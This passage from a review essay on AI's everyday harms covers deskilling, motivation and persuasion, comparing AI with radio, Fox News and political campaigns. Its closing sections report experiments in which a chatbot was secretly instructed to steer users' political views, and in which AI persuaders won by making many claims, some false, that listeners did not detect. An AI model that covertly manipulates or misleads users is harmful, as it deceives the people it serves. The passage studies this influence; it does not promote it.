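The tool sometimes broke down, which let the researchers see how people worked without it. During these outages, workers who had used the AI still handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced. The gain was larger for those who had used it longest and followed its suggestions most closely. If they had only been copying replies, they should have returned to their old speed when the suggestions stopped.

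This is the best evidence that AI can teach people at work, but the breakdowns were short and the test measured mainly how long chats took, so it can't show whether people had come to understand the software they were supporting. Many may have learned only good phrases and the usual order of questions, but those are a large part of the job, and new staff used to spend months picking them up from experience.

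The difference in tasks probably explains why these workers learned from AI and Shen and Tamkin's programmers didn't. A support worker deals with similar problems many times a day. Each time, she reads the customer's message, decides whether the AI's suggestion fits and sees what happens when she sends it. She is in effect studying worked examples written by her best colleagues. The programmers met each problem only once, and those who handed the work to AI never had to decide anything.

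Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters about how they use generative AI for *Resume-ing Control*. Most insisted that they still made the final decision on whom to hire. Yet AI often wrote the job requirements, the scoring guide for interviews and the summary of what each candidate had said, so it had shaped the decision before the recruiter considered it. The interviews suggested a loss of skill that was worst among junior recruiters, who have had the least chance to learn how to judge candidates themselves. The study relied on people's impressions and didn't test anyone's skill. The researchers also contacted 560 people to find most of their participants, and those who agreed to talk may have had stronger views than the rest.

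### Do jobs themselves need less skill?

Deskilling in Braverman's sense happens to jobs, so studying it requires data on jobs rather than test scores. In *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*, Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026) used data from 2011 to 2025 from O*NET, a US government database of the abilities, skills and knowledge that each occupation requires. They estimated each capability's exposure to AI in two ways, one based on AI's progress on standard tests and the other on how much attention scientists and the public were paying to it.

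They found that occupations more exposed to AI came to require a higher level of some capabilities but a narrower range overall. A hypothetical insurance assessor, for instance, might need better judgement about suspicious claims but no longer need to write letters or do calculations. Neither "deskilling" nor "upskilling" describes this change well.

The finding goes against a simple version of Braverman's theory, in which managers keep reducing the skill a job requires. It fits better with Acemoğlu's worry that people learn one task by doing another. If the assessor learned to recognise suspicious claims by writing letters about ordinary ones for years, the next generation may have a harder job and no good way to prepare for it. But the evidence is only a correlation. Most of the period came before ChatGPT, and other technology may have narrowed the same jobs.

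Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, fears that freelancers' skills will decline faster. He argues that clients now have AI do the routine work and hire freelancers to check and correct it, for less than they used to pay for original work. A freelance writer who spends her days correcting AI's mistakes gets little practice at writing, and she has no employer to pay for training. As AI improves, its work will need less correction, and she may lose that work too, without having kept up her writing or learned another skill.

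His main precedent is translation. Translators began correcting machine drafts well before ChatGPT, and agencies pay less for this than for translating from scratch. But correcting a fluent sentence that has the wrong meaning can take more care than writing a new one. Translators at least had professional associations that published recommended rates, while most online freelancers have no such association.

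Rajpal's paper is mostly argument. It draws on interviews he has not yet published and on other people's studies of falling demand for freelance work, and it doesn't measure skill. It also treats lower pay and lower skill as the same thing. Rajpal says that catching a plausible mistake takes real skill, but later calls the work "low-skill repair". If checking is as hard as he first claims, clients are underpaying for a skilled job, and the remedy is better pay. If it is easy, the job has lost skill, and better pay won't stop AI from taking it over. Translation better supports the first reading, though he is probably right that a writer who never writes will get worse at it.

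### Thinking, practice and need

Whether people learn from AI seems to depend mostly on how much of the thinking they do themselves. The students who received hints, the programmers who asked about concepts and the support workers who chose between replies still had to work things out. Those who received finished answers did worse once the AI was gone. Fan points out that this has not been proved, because researchers have randomly assigned people to different kinds of software but never to different ways of thinking. One student may click through hints without reading them, while another may study a finished answer until she understands it. A trial could test this more directly by randomly telling half of the users of one chatbot to ask only for explanations and the other half to ask for solutions, then testing everyone a month later.

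People who have already learned a skill also need to keep practising it. The accountants had not practised for a decade, whereas the Japanese doctors regularly worked in rooms without AI. But the Polish doctors had regular days without AI too, so practice may not protect people who have stopped paying attention. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule sessions with the software off and record how well doctors do with and without it, much as airlines test pilots in simulators. These sessions would help people who already have the skill, but not those who can't get hired as trainees because AI does the work trainees used to do.

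Some lost skills don't matter, as anyone who has forgotten long division can confirm. Suppose that doctors working without AI find adenomas in 28% of patients, that AI raises this to 36%, about the average gain in randomised trials, and that relying on it cuts their unaided rate to 22%. The average across all patients is then

average detection = 36% × share of patients examined with AI + 22% × share examined without it

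This stays above 28% as long as doctors use AI for more than about 43% of patients. A hospital that uses it for nearly everyone would do much better than before, even though its doctors had become worse at working alone. The doctors would be in a weaker position, because they would do worse than before at a hospital without the software. With the actual Polish figures, no share would be high enough, because doctors found fewer adenomas even with AI than they had before it arrived.

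The calculation assumes that AI helps whenever it is on. But AI can be wrong, and then the doctor needs the old skill to notice. Programmers also need skill to check code that AI has written, and Shen and Tamkin's AI users had learned debugging least well. Better models will make fewer errors, but someone who has never learned to find errors won't be able to spot the ones that remain.

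## Whether using AI weakens motivation

The Polish doctors may have found fewer growths because they had lost motivation and stopped looking as hard, rather than because they had lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspected this themselves.

### Why help might sap the will to work

Psychologists often explain effort with expectancy-value theory. In a simple version, people keep working on a problem as long as

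chance of success × value of success > felt cost of the effort

Suppose a student thinks she has an 80% chance of solving a maths problem, solving it is worth £1 to her, and she would make the effort for anything over 50p. She keeps going, because an 80% chance of £1 is worth 80p. AI could change any of these numbers without changing her ability.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) suggests two ways this could happen. A student who is used to getting answers in seconds may find ten minutes of work harder to bear than she used to. If the effort now feels like it costs 90p, she gives up. She then asks AI more often, which makes unaided work feel even slower. A student who never struggles through a problem also doesn't find out what she can do. If she wrongly puts her chance of success at 40%, she gives up even at the old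 cost. She might also decide that success is worth less than £1 if she expects machines to do all such work by the time she has a job.

People also work because they enjoy it, which psychologists call intrinsic motivation. A review, *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, explains that this motivation depends on feeling competent and having some control over the work. A designer may feel more of both if she decides when to use AI and gets more done with it, but less of both if she only approves designs the software produces. So the theory doesn't predict whether AI will raise or lower motivation overall.

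### Giving up on fractions and reading questions

Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems that grew harder, from sums like 3/5 + 1/4 to ones with three steps. For the first 12 problems, about half had a chatbot based on GPT-5 beside the problem. The researchers had already given it the solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The chatbot then disappeared, and everyone did the last three problems alone.

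Participants could skip any problem. They knew that wrong answers carried no penalty and that their pay, $2.60 for about 13 minutes, did not depend on how many they got right. The researchers therefore treated skipping as a sign that someone did not want to try.

People who had used AI skipped 20% of the last three problems, compared with 11% in the control group. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with the chatbot could meet that requirement by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The control group therefore lost many of its weakest members, probably including some who were unmotivated and had skipped most of the problems. Losing them would make the control group look more persistent than the AI group even if AI had no effect.

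The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by giving everyone three easy problems before the chatbot appeared and using those to decide whom to exclude. The control group also had a panel of worked examples, which was removed at the same point as the chatbot, so that both groups lost something. The gap in skipping shrank, with rates of 10% in the chatbot group and 7% in the control group, and was no longer statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a fall in skipping of about two percentage points to a rise of about six.

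The third experiment used reading questions like those in American college entrance tests. The 201 participants read two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether video gaming is a sport, and chose how one author would reply to the other. They answered five questions with or without AI and then three more alone. The researchers counted an answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in that time.

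| Last three questions, without AI | People analysed | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group | Correct, AI group | Correct, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 20% | 11% | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 10% | 7% | 71% | 77% |
| Reading | 168 | 8% | 1% | 76% | 89% |

In the reading experiment, the AI group skipped about 20 of 255 questions and the control group only two or three of 249. The difference was significant, but so few questions were skipped that a handful of bored participants could have changed the result noticeably.

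After the improved fractions experiment, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used the chatbot and checked some of their answers against the chat records.

| How people used the chatbot | People | Skipped afterwards | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 189 | 13% | 65% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 5% | 76% |
| Did not use it | 37 | 7% | 89% |
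| Control group, no chatbot | 277 | 7% | 77% |

Skipping rose mostly among people who had asked for answers outright. This fits what Shen and Tamkin saw among programmers, but people chose for themselves whether to ask for answers. The 37 people who ignored the chatbot worked without AI, just like the control group, yet got 89% right against the control group's 77%. Most likely they were keener or better at fractions to begin with, although the groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems. People who asked for answers may likewise have cared less from the start. To find out whether asking for answers caused the skipping, researchers would have to assign some people to a chatbot that gives only hints, as Bastani and colleagues did in Turkey.

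### What a fifteen-minute test can show

The improved fractions experiment is good evidence that copying answers for a few minutes makes people do worse straight afterwards, but weaker evidence that it reduces their motivation. Liu and colleagues call skipping a measure of motivation "independent of ability", but people also skip problems they find hard, and the control group had just solved eleven fraction problems by hand. One of the three final problems was an exact repeat of an earlier one, and someone who had worked it out ten minutes before had less reason to skip it than someone who had pasted in the answer.

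Skipping can't explain all of the lower scores either. The researchers marked skipped problems as wrong, so the scores reflect both giving up and making mistakes. In the improved experiment, people who had used AI correctly answered about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with about 83% for the control group. That gap could come from less practice or from trying less hard.

Participants weren't paid for correct answers, so little except willingness kept them working. This makes the test sensitive, but also unlike most work, where skipping a task can have consequences. An accountant who skips a column of figures may lose a client, while a participant who skips a fraction problem gets the same $3.40 sooner. People who had just had a chatbot do eleven problems for them may also have concluded that the researchers didn't much mind how the rest got done. An experiment that paid for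 each correct answer could show whether the effect persists when giving up means losing money.

The control group had done more thinking by the time it reached the final problems, so tiredness probably made its members more likely to quit. The experiments may therefore understate the effect on a rested person.

Nobody tested the participants again an hour or a day later. Their reluctance might have been brief irritation at losing a tool, or the start of a habit that daily use would strengthen. Liu and colleagues say they can't tell which, and present lasting harm only as a possibility. They also connect their results to gradual disempowerment, since people who have stopped trying would be easier to replace. That would require an effect lasting years, and fifteen minutes of working on fractions provides very little evidence of one.

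### Boredom after ChatGPT

*AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) describes four experiments by Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025), in which about 3,500 people did office tasks such as drafting an email, writing a Facebook post and reviewing a subordinate's performance. Some used ChatGPT for the first task but not the second, while others used it for neither. People who went from using ChatGPT to working without it reported an 11% drop in intrinsic motivation and a 20% rise in boredom.

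These are relative changes in people's ratings of their own feelings. If someone had rated their motivation 4.5 on a seven-point scale, an 11% drop would take it to 4.0. They would feel less motivated but might work just as hard, especially if they wanted to impress their boss.

The researchers' explanation is that people felt less in charge of what they had produced with ChatGPT and so less connected to the work. But people's sense of control rose when they went back to working alone, so if control were all that mattered, motivation should have risen too. A simpler explanation is that writing a performance review, already dull, seems duller after a machine has just written something similar in seconds. This is close to Liu and colleagues' idea that AI changes how long people think a task ought to take.

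How managers divide work between people and AI may also matter. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* found that workers can become less satisfied and produce worse work when they have only a passive role in the early creative stage. The effect may be greatest for people who were already good writers. Wu and colleagues similarly recommend that AI outline a performance review and the manager write it, but their experiments did not compare this with ordinary use of ChatGPT.

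By contrast, *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites several reviews and experiments in which students became more motivated with AI-assisted teaching. These findings are compatible with Wu and colleagues' results, because a student can enjoy work more with AI and less once it is gone. The overall effect on motivation then depends on how often people have to work without AI, and for most office workers that is becoming rare.

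### Well-being in real jobs

Surveys of workers cover months or years of AI use, but they rarely measure motivation. Most measure satisfaction instead, and a person can be satisfied with a job while making little effort. The surveys also compare people who chose their jobs, so differences between AI users and others may have causes other than AI.

*AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) comes closest to measuring motivation. It uses a representative 2023 survey of 5,742 employees in Finland, which asked about satisfaction and whether people felt enthusiastic about their work, happy when absorbed in it, and strong and vigorous on the job. Employees who used AI were more satisfied on average than those in workplaces without it. Most of that difference disappeared when the researchers compared people with similar occupations, education and health, and the rest could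 easily be chance.

AI users, however, still scored 0.12 standard deviations higher on enthusiasm after these adjustments, and people who said AI was essential to their work scored 0.36 higher. This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI weakened motivation. But only 99 people said AI was essential, and in 2023 many of them were probably enthusiasts who had sought out the technology. The survey also counted older tools such as machine translation as AI.

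A study of German workers shows how much such results can depend on the method. In the version that IZA, a network of labour economists, described in 2023, Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella used a long-running household survey and found that workers in occupations exposed to AI had become less satisfied with their lives and jobs since 2015. In the version published in 2025, their main analysis found no significant harm to well-being. A small negative effect appeared only when they used workers' own reports of how much AI they encountered. The data ended in 2020, before ChatGPT, so the study offers little evidence about people who now work with a chatbot all day.

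More recent American data link AI use at work to slightly higher life satisfaction. *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* used a 2026 survey that asked employed adults which of 11 kinds of task they did with AI. About half used it for none. People who used AI for one standard deviation more tasks reported life satisfaction 0.11 standard deviations higher on average, after the researchers adjusted for income, occupation and working from home. People who were already doing well may simply have had better access to AI.

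In the 2023 version of their study of customer-support staff, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond reported that workers were less likely to quit once they had the AI tool. Such behavior can be more informative than survey answers. It doesn't prove that the workers liked the job more, but a tool that made the job unbearable would have led more of them to quit.

One widely cited finding deserves no weight. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released a paper about more than 1,000 scientists at a materials company. He claimed that AI had greatly increased their discoveries and that 82% of them had become less satisfied, largely because AI had taken over the creative part of their work. Acemoğlu and other economists praised the paper. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and asked for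 its withdrawal. People still repeat the finding, partly because it fits the argument that AI causes everyday harms.

### Working more, not less

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found the opposite problem to demotivation at a technology company with 200 employees. Employees with AI worked faster and did more, often without anyone asking them to, Xingqi Maggie Ye said in an interview with Counts. Ye observed the company for eight months, and she and Aruna Ranganathan interviewed more than 40 of its employees.

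The workers using AI took on tasks that colleagues used to do or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so they began to lose the breaks in their day. They also worked on several tasks at once, for instance reviewing code while an AI agent did something else. In the moment, they described having momentum and feeling able to do more. When they thought about their work as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off.

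Ye fears a cycle in which workers produce more, managers come to expect it, and the extra work that people took on out of enthusiasm becomes the minimum. Workers might then lose motivation because they are exhausted, rather than because AI gives them easy answers. The study can't show how common this is. It covers one company in an industry known for long hours, has no comparison group, and was still in progress when the researchers described it. But it seriously weakens the simple claim that people who can ask a machine stop wanting to try. These employees had interesting work and chose how to use the software, whereas Liu and colleagues' participants had a dull task and no reason to do more of it than required.

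Employees at the company in the Berkeley study chose to fill the hours that AI saved them with more work, whereas Schneier and Sanders imagined managers filling a doctor's saved hours with more patients. If the employees received no extra pay, the firm benefited much as it would have if a manager had ordered the extra work.

### When software is the boss

Many people don't choose how AI is used in their work, because their employer uses it to manage them. Under this practice, called algorithmic management, software assigns tasks, tracks workers and rates their performance. If motivation depends on having some control over the work, AI probably damages it most when used this way.

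An experimental study by Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek (2024), *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance*, supports this. When people believed that an algorithm rather than a person was monitoring them, they felt they had less freedom and complained more. In one experiment they also came up with fewer ideas. The effect on their feelings was weaker when they thought the monitoring was meant to help them improve rather than to judge them. The tasks were short, and an employee who has worked under such a system for a year may have stopped noticing it or come to hate it.

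There is less evidence from real workplaces. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* found that, among more than 8,000 employees in the European Union, those exposed to AI systems, automatic allocation of tasks and automated tracking reported slightly lower life satisfaction and financial security. The data did not support the explanation the researchers had expected, that workers felt worse because they saw the technology as a threat. The study also measured helpful AI and monitoring software together, so surveillance alone could have a larger effect. And people in closely monitored jobs, such as warehouse work, often have low pay and little security anyway.

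### Do people study less because they expect AI to do the work?

Kulveit and colleagues predicted that people would stop investing in skills they expected machines to match. Even people who have never used AI might do this. A teenager, for example, might give up programming after reading that programmers have no future.

In a poll described in Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026), 47% of enrolled American students said they had considered changing their field of study because of AI, either "a great deal" or "a fair amount". *Computer science enrollment is plunging* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of undergraduates in computing at four-year colleges was 8.4% lower in spring 2026 than a year earlier. Graduate enrolment had fallen by 14% the previous autumn, though many graduate students in computing come from abroad and had faced tighter visa rules.

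Students seem to be leaving computer science because the market for junior programmers is weak, not because they have given up on learning or believe that all mental work is doomed. They have responded to job markets in this way before. A Goldman Sachs analysis reported by Fortune (2026) found that computer science and programming each lost more than 10% of their students in the 2025–26 academic year, while healthcare and engineering grew by about 3% on average. Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, found that enrolment in the degrees most exposed to AI was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017, because growth in fields such as engineering more than made up for the fall in computing. These degrees also lead to the highest pay.

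Some students may be enrolling and then trying less. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) reports interviews in which several computing students doubted that their effort would make much difference to their learning or careers. One had noticed classmates using pessimism about jobs to excuse letting AI do their work, reasoning that if they could use AI in the future anyway, they might as well use it now. In terms of expectancy-value theory, these students put a lower value on success. Interviews can show that people reason this way but not how many do, and the excuse students give for avoiding homework may not be the real reason they avoid it.

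Records of study time cover far more students. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), the study mentioned earlier of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform, compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require drawing on an interactive graph. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell by 26.9% among college students, 31.3% among high-school students and 9.0% among middle-school students. Ten- and eleven-year-olds showed no detectable change. These times are not enough to tell whether students had lost faith in learning mathematics, because a student who cares only about her marks would also paste in the problems, even if she expected mathematics to always be valuable.

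Among adults, fear of AI is common in some countries but hasn't clearly changed what people do. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. In Finland, Bryson and colleagues found that the share of employees who thought technology might soon replace their work was 7.9% in 2018 and 7.8% in 2023. They followed the 2018 group through official records for five years and found that the worried employees were no more likely than the others to change occupation or go back to studying. The records don't cover short courses or effort at work, so we can't tell from them whether fear made anyone stop trying. The fears were also about the technology of 2018.

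*Adapting to AI*, a randomised field experiment registered in 2026, will give some undergraduates at a large state university information about how generative AI has changed various occupations, give others unrelated information, and use university records to follow what they study. If the informed students merely swap one demanding degree for another, Kulveit and colleagues' prediction will look weaker. If they take easier courses or drop out, expectations about AI will have reduced their learning before AI has taken any jobs from them.

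## How well AI persuades, compared with radio, television and canvassers

Manipulation, the fourth part of the everyday-harms argument, is about deliberate influence. It doesn't include a news story about AI that puts a student off programming when the writer had no such aim. Earlier critics feared manipulation through radio, television and targeted advertising, so there is a long record to compare AI with.

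### How to measure persuasion

DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a review of research on advertising, elections and fundraising, compare messages by their persuasion rate. This is the percentage of people who change their behaviour, among those who received the message and were not already persuaded:

persuasion rate = difference in behaviour ÷ (difference in share who received the message × share not already persuaded)

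A small rise in turnout can reflect a high rate of persuasion. Suppose 1,000 people in a town of 10,000 voters receive letters urging them to vote, and 800 of them would have voted anyway. If the letters raise the town's turnout by one percentage point, they add 100 voters. The persuasion rate is 50%, because those 100 are half of the 200 recipients who would not otherwise have voted.

The persuasion rate shows how strong a message is, but not how much it changes an election. For that we have to multiply three numbers:

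change in the total = share of people reached × average effect on each person reached × share of the effect that lasts

The letters reached 10% of the town and raised turnout among those people by 10 points. If the whole effect lasts until election day, turnout across the town rises by one point. A very persuasive message can therefore have little overall effect if it reaches few people or they soon forget it.

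Persuasion rates vary widely. In a 1998 election in New Haven, Connecticut, among people who would otherwise have stayed at home, canvassers who knocked on doors persuaded about 16% of those they reached to vote, while mailed cards persuaded 1%. Advertisers often do no better than the cards. When the brewer Anheuser-Busch experimented with its television advertising in the early 1960s, sales rose both where it advertised more and where it advertised less, so the company cut its advertising in most places.

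### German radio before and after Hitler took power

The Weimar government and the Nazis both used German radio for political ends within a few years of each other. Until 1929 it broadcast mostly music, plays and lectures. The Weimar government then added political news slanted in its favour and kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took control of radio, five weeks before the last election in which other parties could compete.

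*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares areas with strong and weak signals to estimate how radio affected the Nazi vote. It calculates that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%, and 41.0% in March 1933 instead of 43.9%. By that estimate, radio accounts for about a quarter of the Nazis' gain between November 1932 and March 1933. During the March campaign, the Nazis also arrested Communist leaders and attacked their opponents' meetings.

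Engineers did not place transmitters at random, so areas with good reception might have voted differently anyway. But signal strength made no significant difference to the Nazi vote in 1928, before radio carried political news, which makes this explanation less likely.

Assuming that four voters listened to each radio set, the persuasion rate was about 37% for the government's broadcasts in 1930 and 10% for the Nazis' in 1933. Turning people against a party is easier than making them vote for one, because people who turn against a party can stay at home. Many of the poor workers the Nazis were trying to win over also had no radio. The difference in rates therefore doesn't mean that the democrats were better propagandists.

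The effect of Nazi radio also depended on what listeners already believed. Once the dictatorship was secure and controlled every station, radio led to more antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer* in cities with a long history of antisemitism, which Adena and colleagues judged partly by whether there had been pogroms during the Black Death. It also led to more deportations of Jews, most of which followed denunciations by other Germans. In cities with Jewish communities but no such history, radio reduced both the letters and the deportations.

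### Fox News

Fox News, a conservative channel, launched in October 1996, and American cable companies added it at different times, often for reasons unrelated to local politics. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect*, used these differences to compare 9,256 towns. Between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that got the channel. That is about 200,000 votes nationwide, in an election that George W. Bush won by carrying Florida by 537 votes.

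Most people in these towns didn't watch Fox News, so its effect on those who did was much larger than half a point. It persuaded 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, if a viewer is anyone who remembered watching in the past week. The estimate rises to between 11% and 28% when only people who watched for at least one full half-hour in a week are counted.

An earlier draft of the study found no effect, but Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) later used new data and found an effect roughly as large as the one in the final version. They also found that the effect grew between 2000 and 2008, as more people watched and the channel became more conservative. This growth is hard to explain if viewers learn to allow for a channel's bias, since the channel's politics were well known by then. One possible reason is that people kept watching, so the channel could influence them again every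 evening.

### Campaigns and Cambridge Analytica

Political campaigns seem to have much less influence than Fox News on how people vote. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. In most of them, campaigns sent letters, phoned people or knocked on their doors. In the last two months before a general election, such contact changed hardly anyone's choice of candidate. The best estimate is that it persuaded one voter in 800, and the highest estimate consistent with the data is one in 175.

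Campaigns that contacted people many months before an election often changed their minds at first, but the effect faded before they voted. Kalla and Broockman think the main obstacle is the party label. By election day, most Americans have heard the arguments and know which party they support. Campaigns did better on ballot measures, where people vote directly on a policy with no party named beside it. Contact moved those votes by about three points.

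The New Haven canvassers had more success partly because they were asking people to vote, not to change sides. Campaigns can also improve their results by experimenting early to find out which voters are open to persuasion. In a summary of their research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that this gained one organisation 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state than choosing voters from polls and intuition. But few campaigns can afford such experiments, which don't always identify voters who can be persuaded.

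Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, claimed to have a far more powerful method: tailoring messages to voters' personalities. It had obtained data on Facebook users from an academic at Cambridge University. In 2018 Channel 4 News secretly filmed its chief executive, Alexander Nix, taking credit for the data work and targeting in Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), investigated Cambridge Analytica for three years and examined 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. It found that the company had bought large amounts of personal data, mainly about American voters, but had built its models mostly with off-the-shelf tools. Some staff were worried by their bosses' public claims about the company's influence. The regulator also found that the company had played no part in the Brexit referendum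 beyond some early enquiries.

The headline of the International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020) went too far, because the regulator had criticised the company's handling of data and said it would probably have faced further action if it had stayed in business. The investigation was about data protection, so it can't show how many votes the company changed. But a large effect is unlikely if the tools were ordinary and campaign contact of any kind rarely changes votes. Companies that sell persuasion have a reason to exaggerate how well it works, so experiments are a better guide than their claims.

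### AI against debaters and canvassers

In experiments, AI has large effects on people who agree to talk to it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100. They then typically spent 14 minutes exchanging text messages with a human or an AI that argued for the policy, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell people whether they were talking to a human.

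| Who argued | Preparation | Points gained | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Helped choose the topics, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

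AI moved people by about 13 points on a scale of agreement, which doesn't mean that 13% of people changed sides. Among those who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of humans.

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four were world champions, and the best performers could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they could see how the researchers had instructed the AI and what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

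The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and length. It normally replied with almost 300 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. With the limits, the AI and the debaters did equally well (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The AI therefore seems to have won by saying much more, rather than by choosing better what to say in 50 words.

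The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation without the limit and about 12 with it. Across the groups of humans and versions of the AI, those that made more claims were more persuasive. The number of *accurate* claims predicted persuasiveness less well than the total number did. People whose partner made many false claims were hardly any more likely to think they had been lied to. This is worrying, but it doesn't mean AI has to mislead people to persuade them, since some of the models were more accurate than the humans.

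Part of AI's lead probably came from how the experiments were set up. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared answers or start typing while they waited for a reply, as a real campaign worker could. They were also strangers, and a friend or family doctor might do better with the same words.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Their partner was either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence. This is better evidence than a survey answer because people gave up real money, though at most £1 each.

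The experiment also tested the canvassers in writing, which is probably not how they are most persuasive. It does not show that an AI could match the door-to-door appeal that DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe, in which about 30% of the people who opened the door gave money.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The people in those experiments had agreed to listen to an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well a chatbot persuades people who are using it for their own purposes.

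The researchers built their own chatbot, with web search and other familiar features, and paid 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone. A supporter of the idea who asked for advice on saving money might also get a sentence or two about the drawbacks of a basic income. The chatbot could raise the subject only once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally.

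Everyone else used the chatbot without this instruction for the same eight weeks. At the end, about 510 of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. The table compares the two methods. The right-hand column shows how far views on a payment of $1,500 a month shifted toward the side the chatbot argued.

| | Effect on attitudes, in standard deviations | Effect on opinion of a $1,500 payment |
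|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect on the $1,500 question could easily be zero, and it was only just statistically significant on the wider measure of attitudes, which combined three questions. The open conversation had a persuasion rate of at least 21%, since allowing for people who already agreed can only raise the figure. That is higher than the 10% to 20% that DellaVigna and Gentzkow give for partisan news, but those studies mostly looked at how people voted, whereas Velez and colleagues asked a survey question straight after the conversation.

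One reason the covert method did so badly is that 40% of the people in that group never encountered the argument. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of their conversations, although the researchers had chosen it for its relevance to work, money and AI. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the argument. The researchers then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested financial topics on its home page, which nearly doubled that share by the end.

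Low reach can't be the whole explanation, however. The instruction raised the share of people who met the argument by 51 percentage points. If a covert mention had been as persuasive as an open conversation, the covert effect would therefore have been about half the size of the open one, or 0.18 standard deviations. Instead, the estimated effect on people who did meet the argument was 0.068, only 19% of the effect of an open conversation:

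0.36 × 51% × 19% ≈ 0.034 standard deviations

Low reach therefore cut the effect roughly in half, and the weak message removed about four fifths of what was left. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI persuades by providing a lot of information. Hearing the argument more often didn't seem to make it more persuasive. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those whose topics gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

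People in the covert group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company could make its chatbot argue harder or more often, but people would then notice more easily, as they did when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok brought up South African politics in conversations about baseball.

Covert persuasion could have a larger effect than the study found. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, but a company could train the model itself to persuade. They also told people at the start that they might come across persuasive information. On the other hand, they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose a policy on which few Americans have firm opinions. Views on abortion or a presidential candidate would probably be harder to shift.

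### From one conversation to a whole electorate

Suppose a country with a million voters holds a referendum on basic income, and 5% of them have an open conversation with a chatbot that argues for it. If support among these 50,000 people rises by 21 percentage points, the campaign gains 10,500 votes, or about one point of the total vote. This matches the estimate for eight weeks of covert argument, although each open conversation is far more persuasive.

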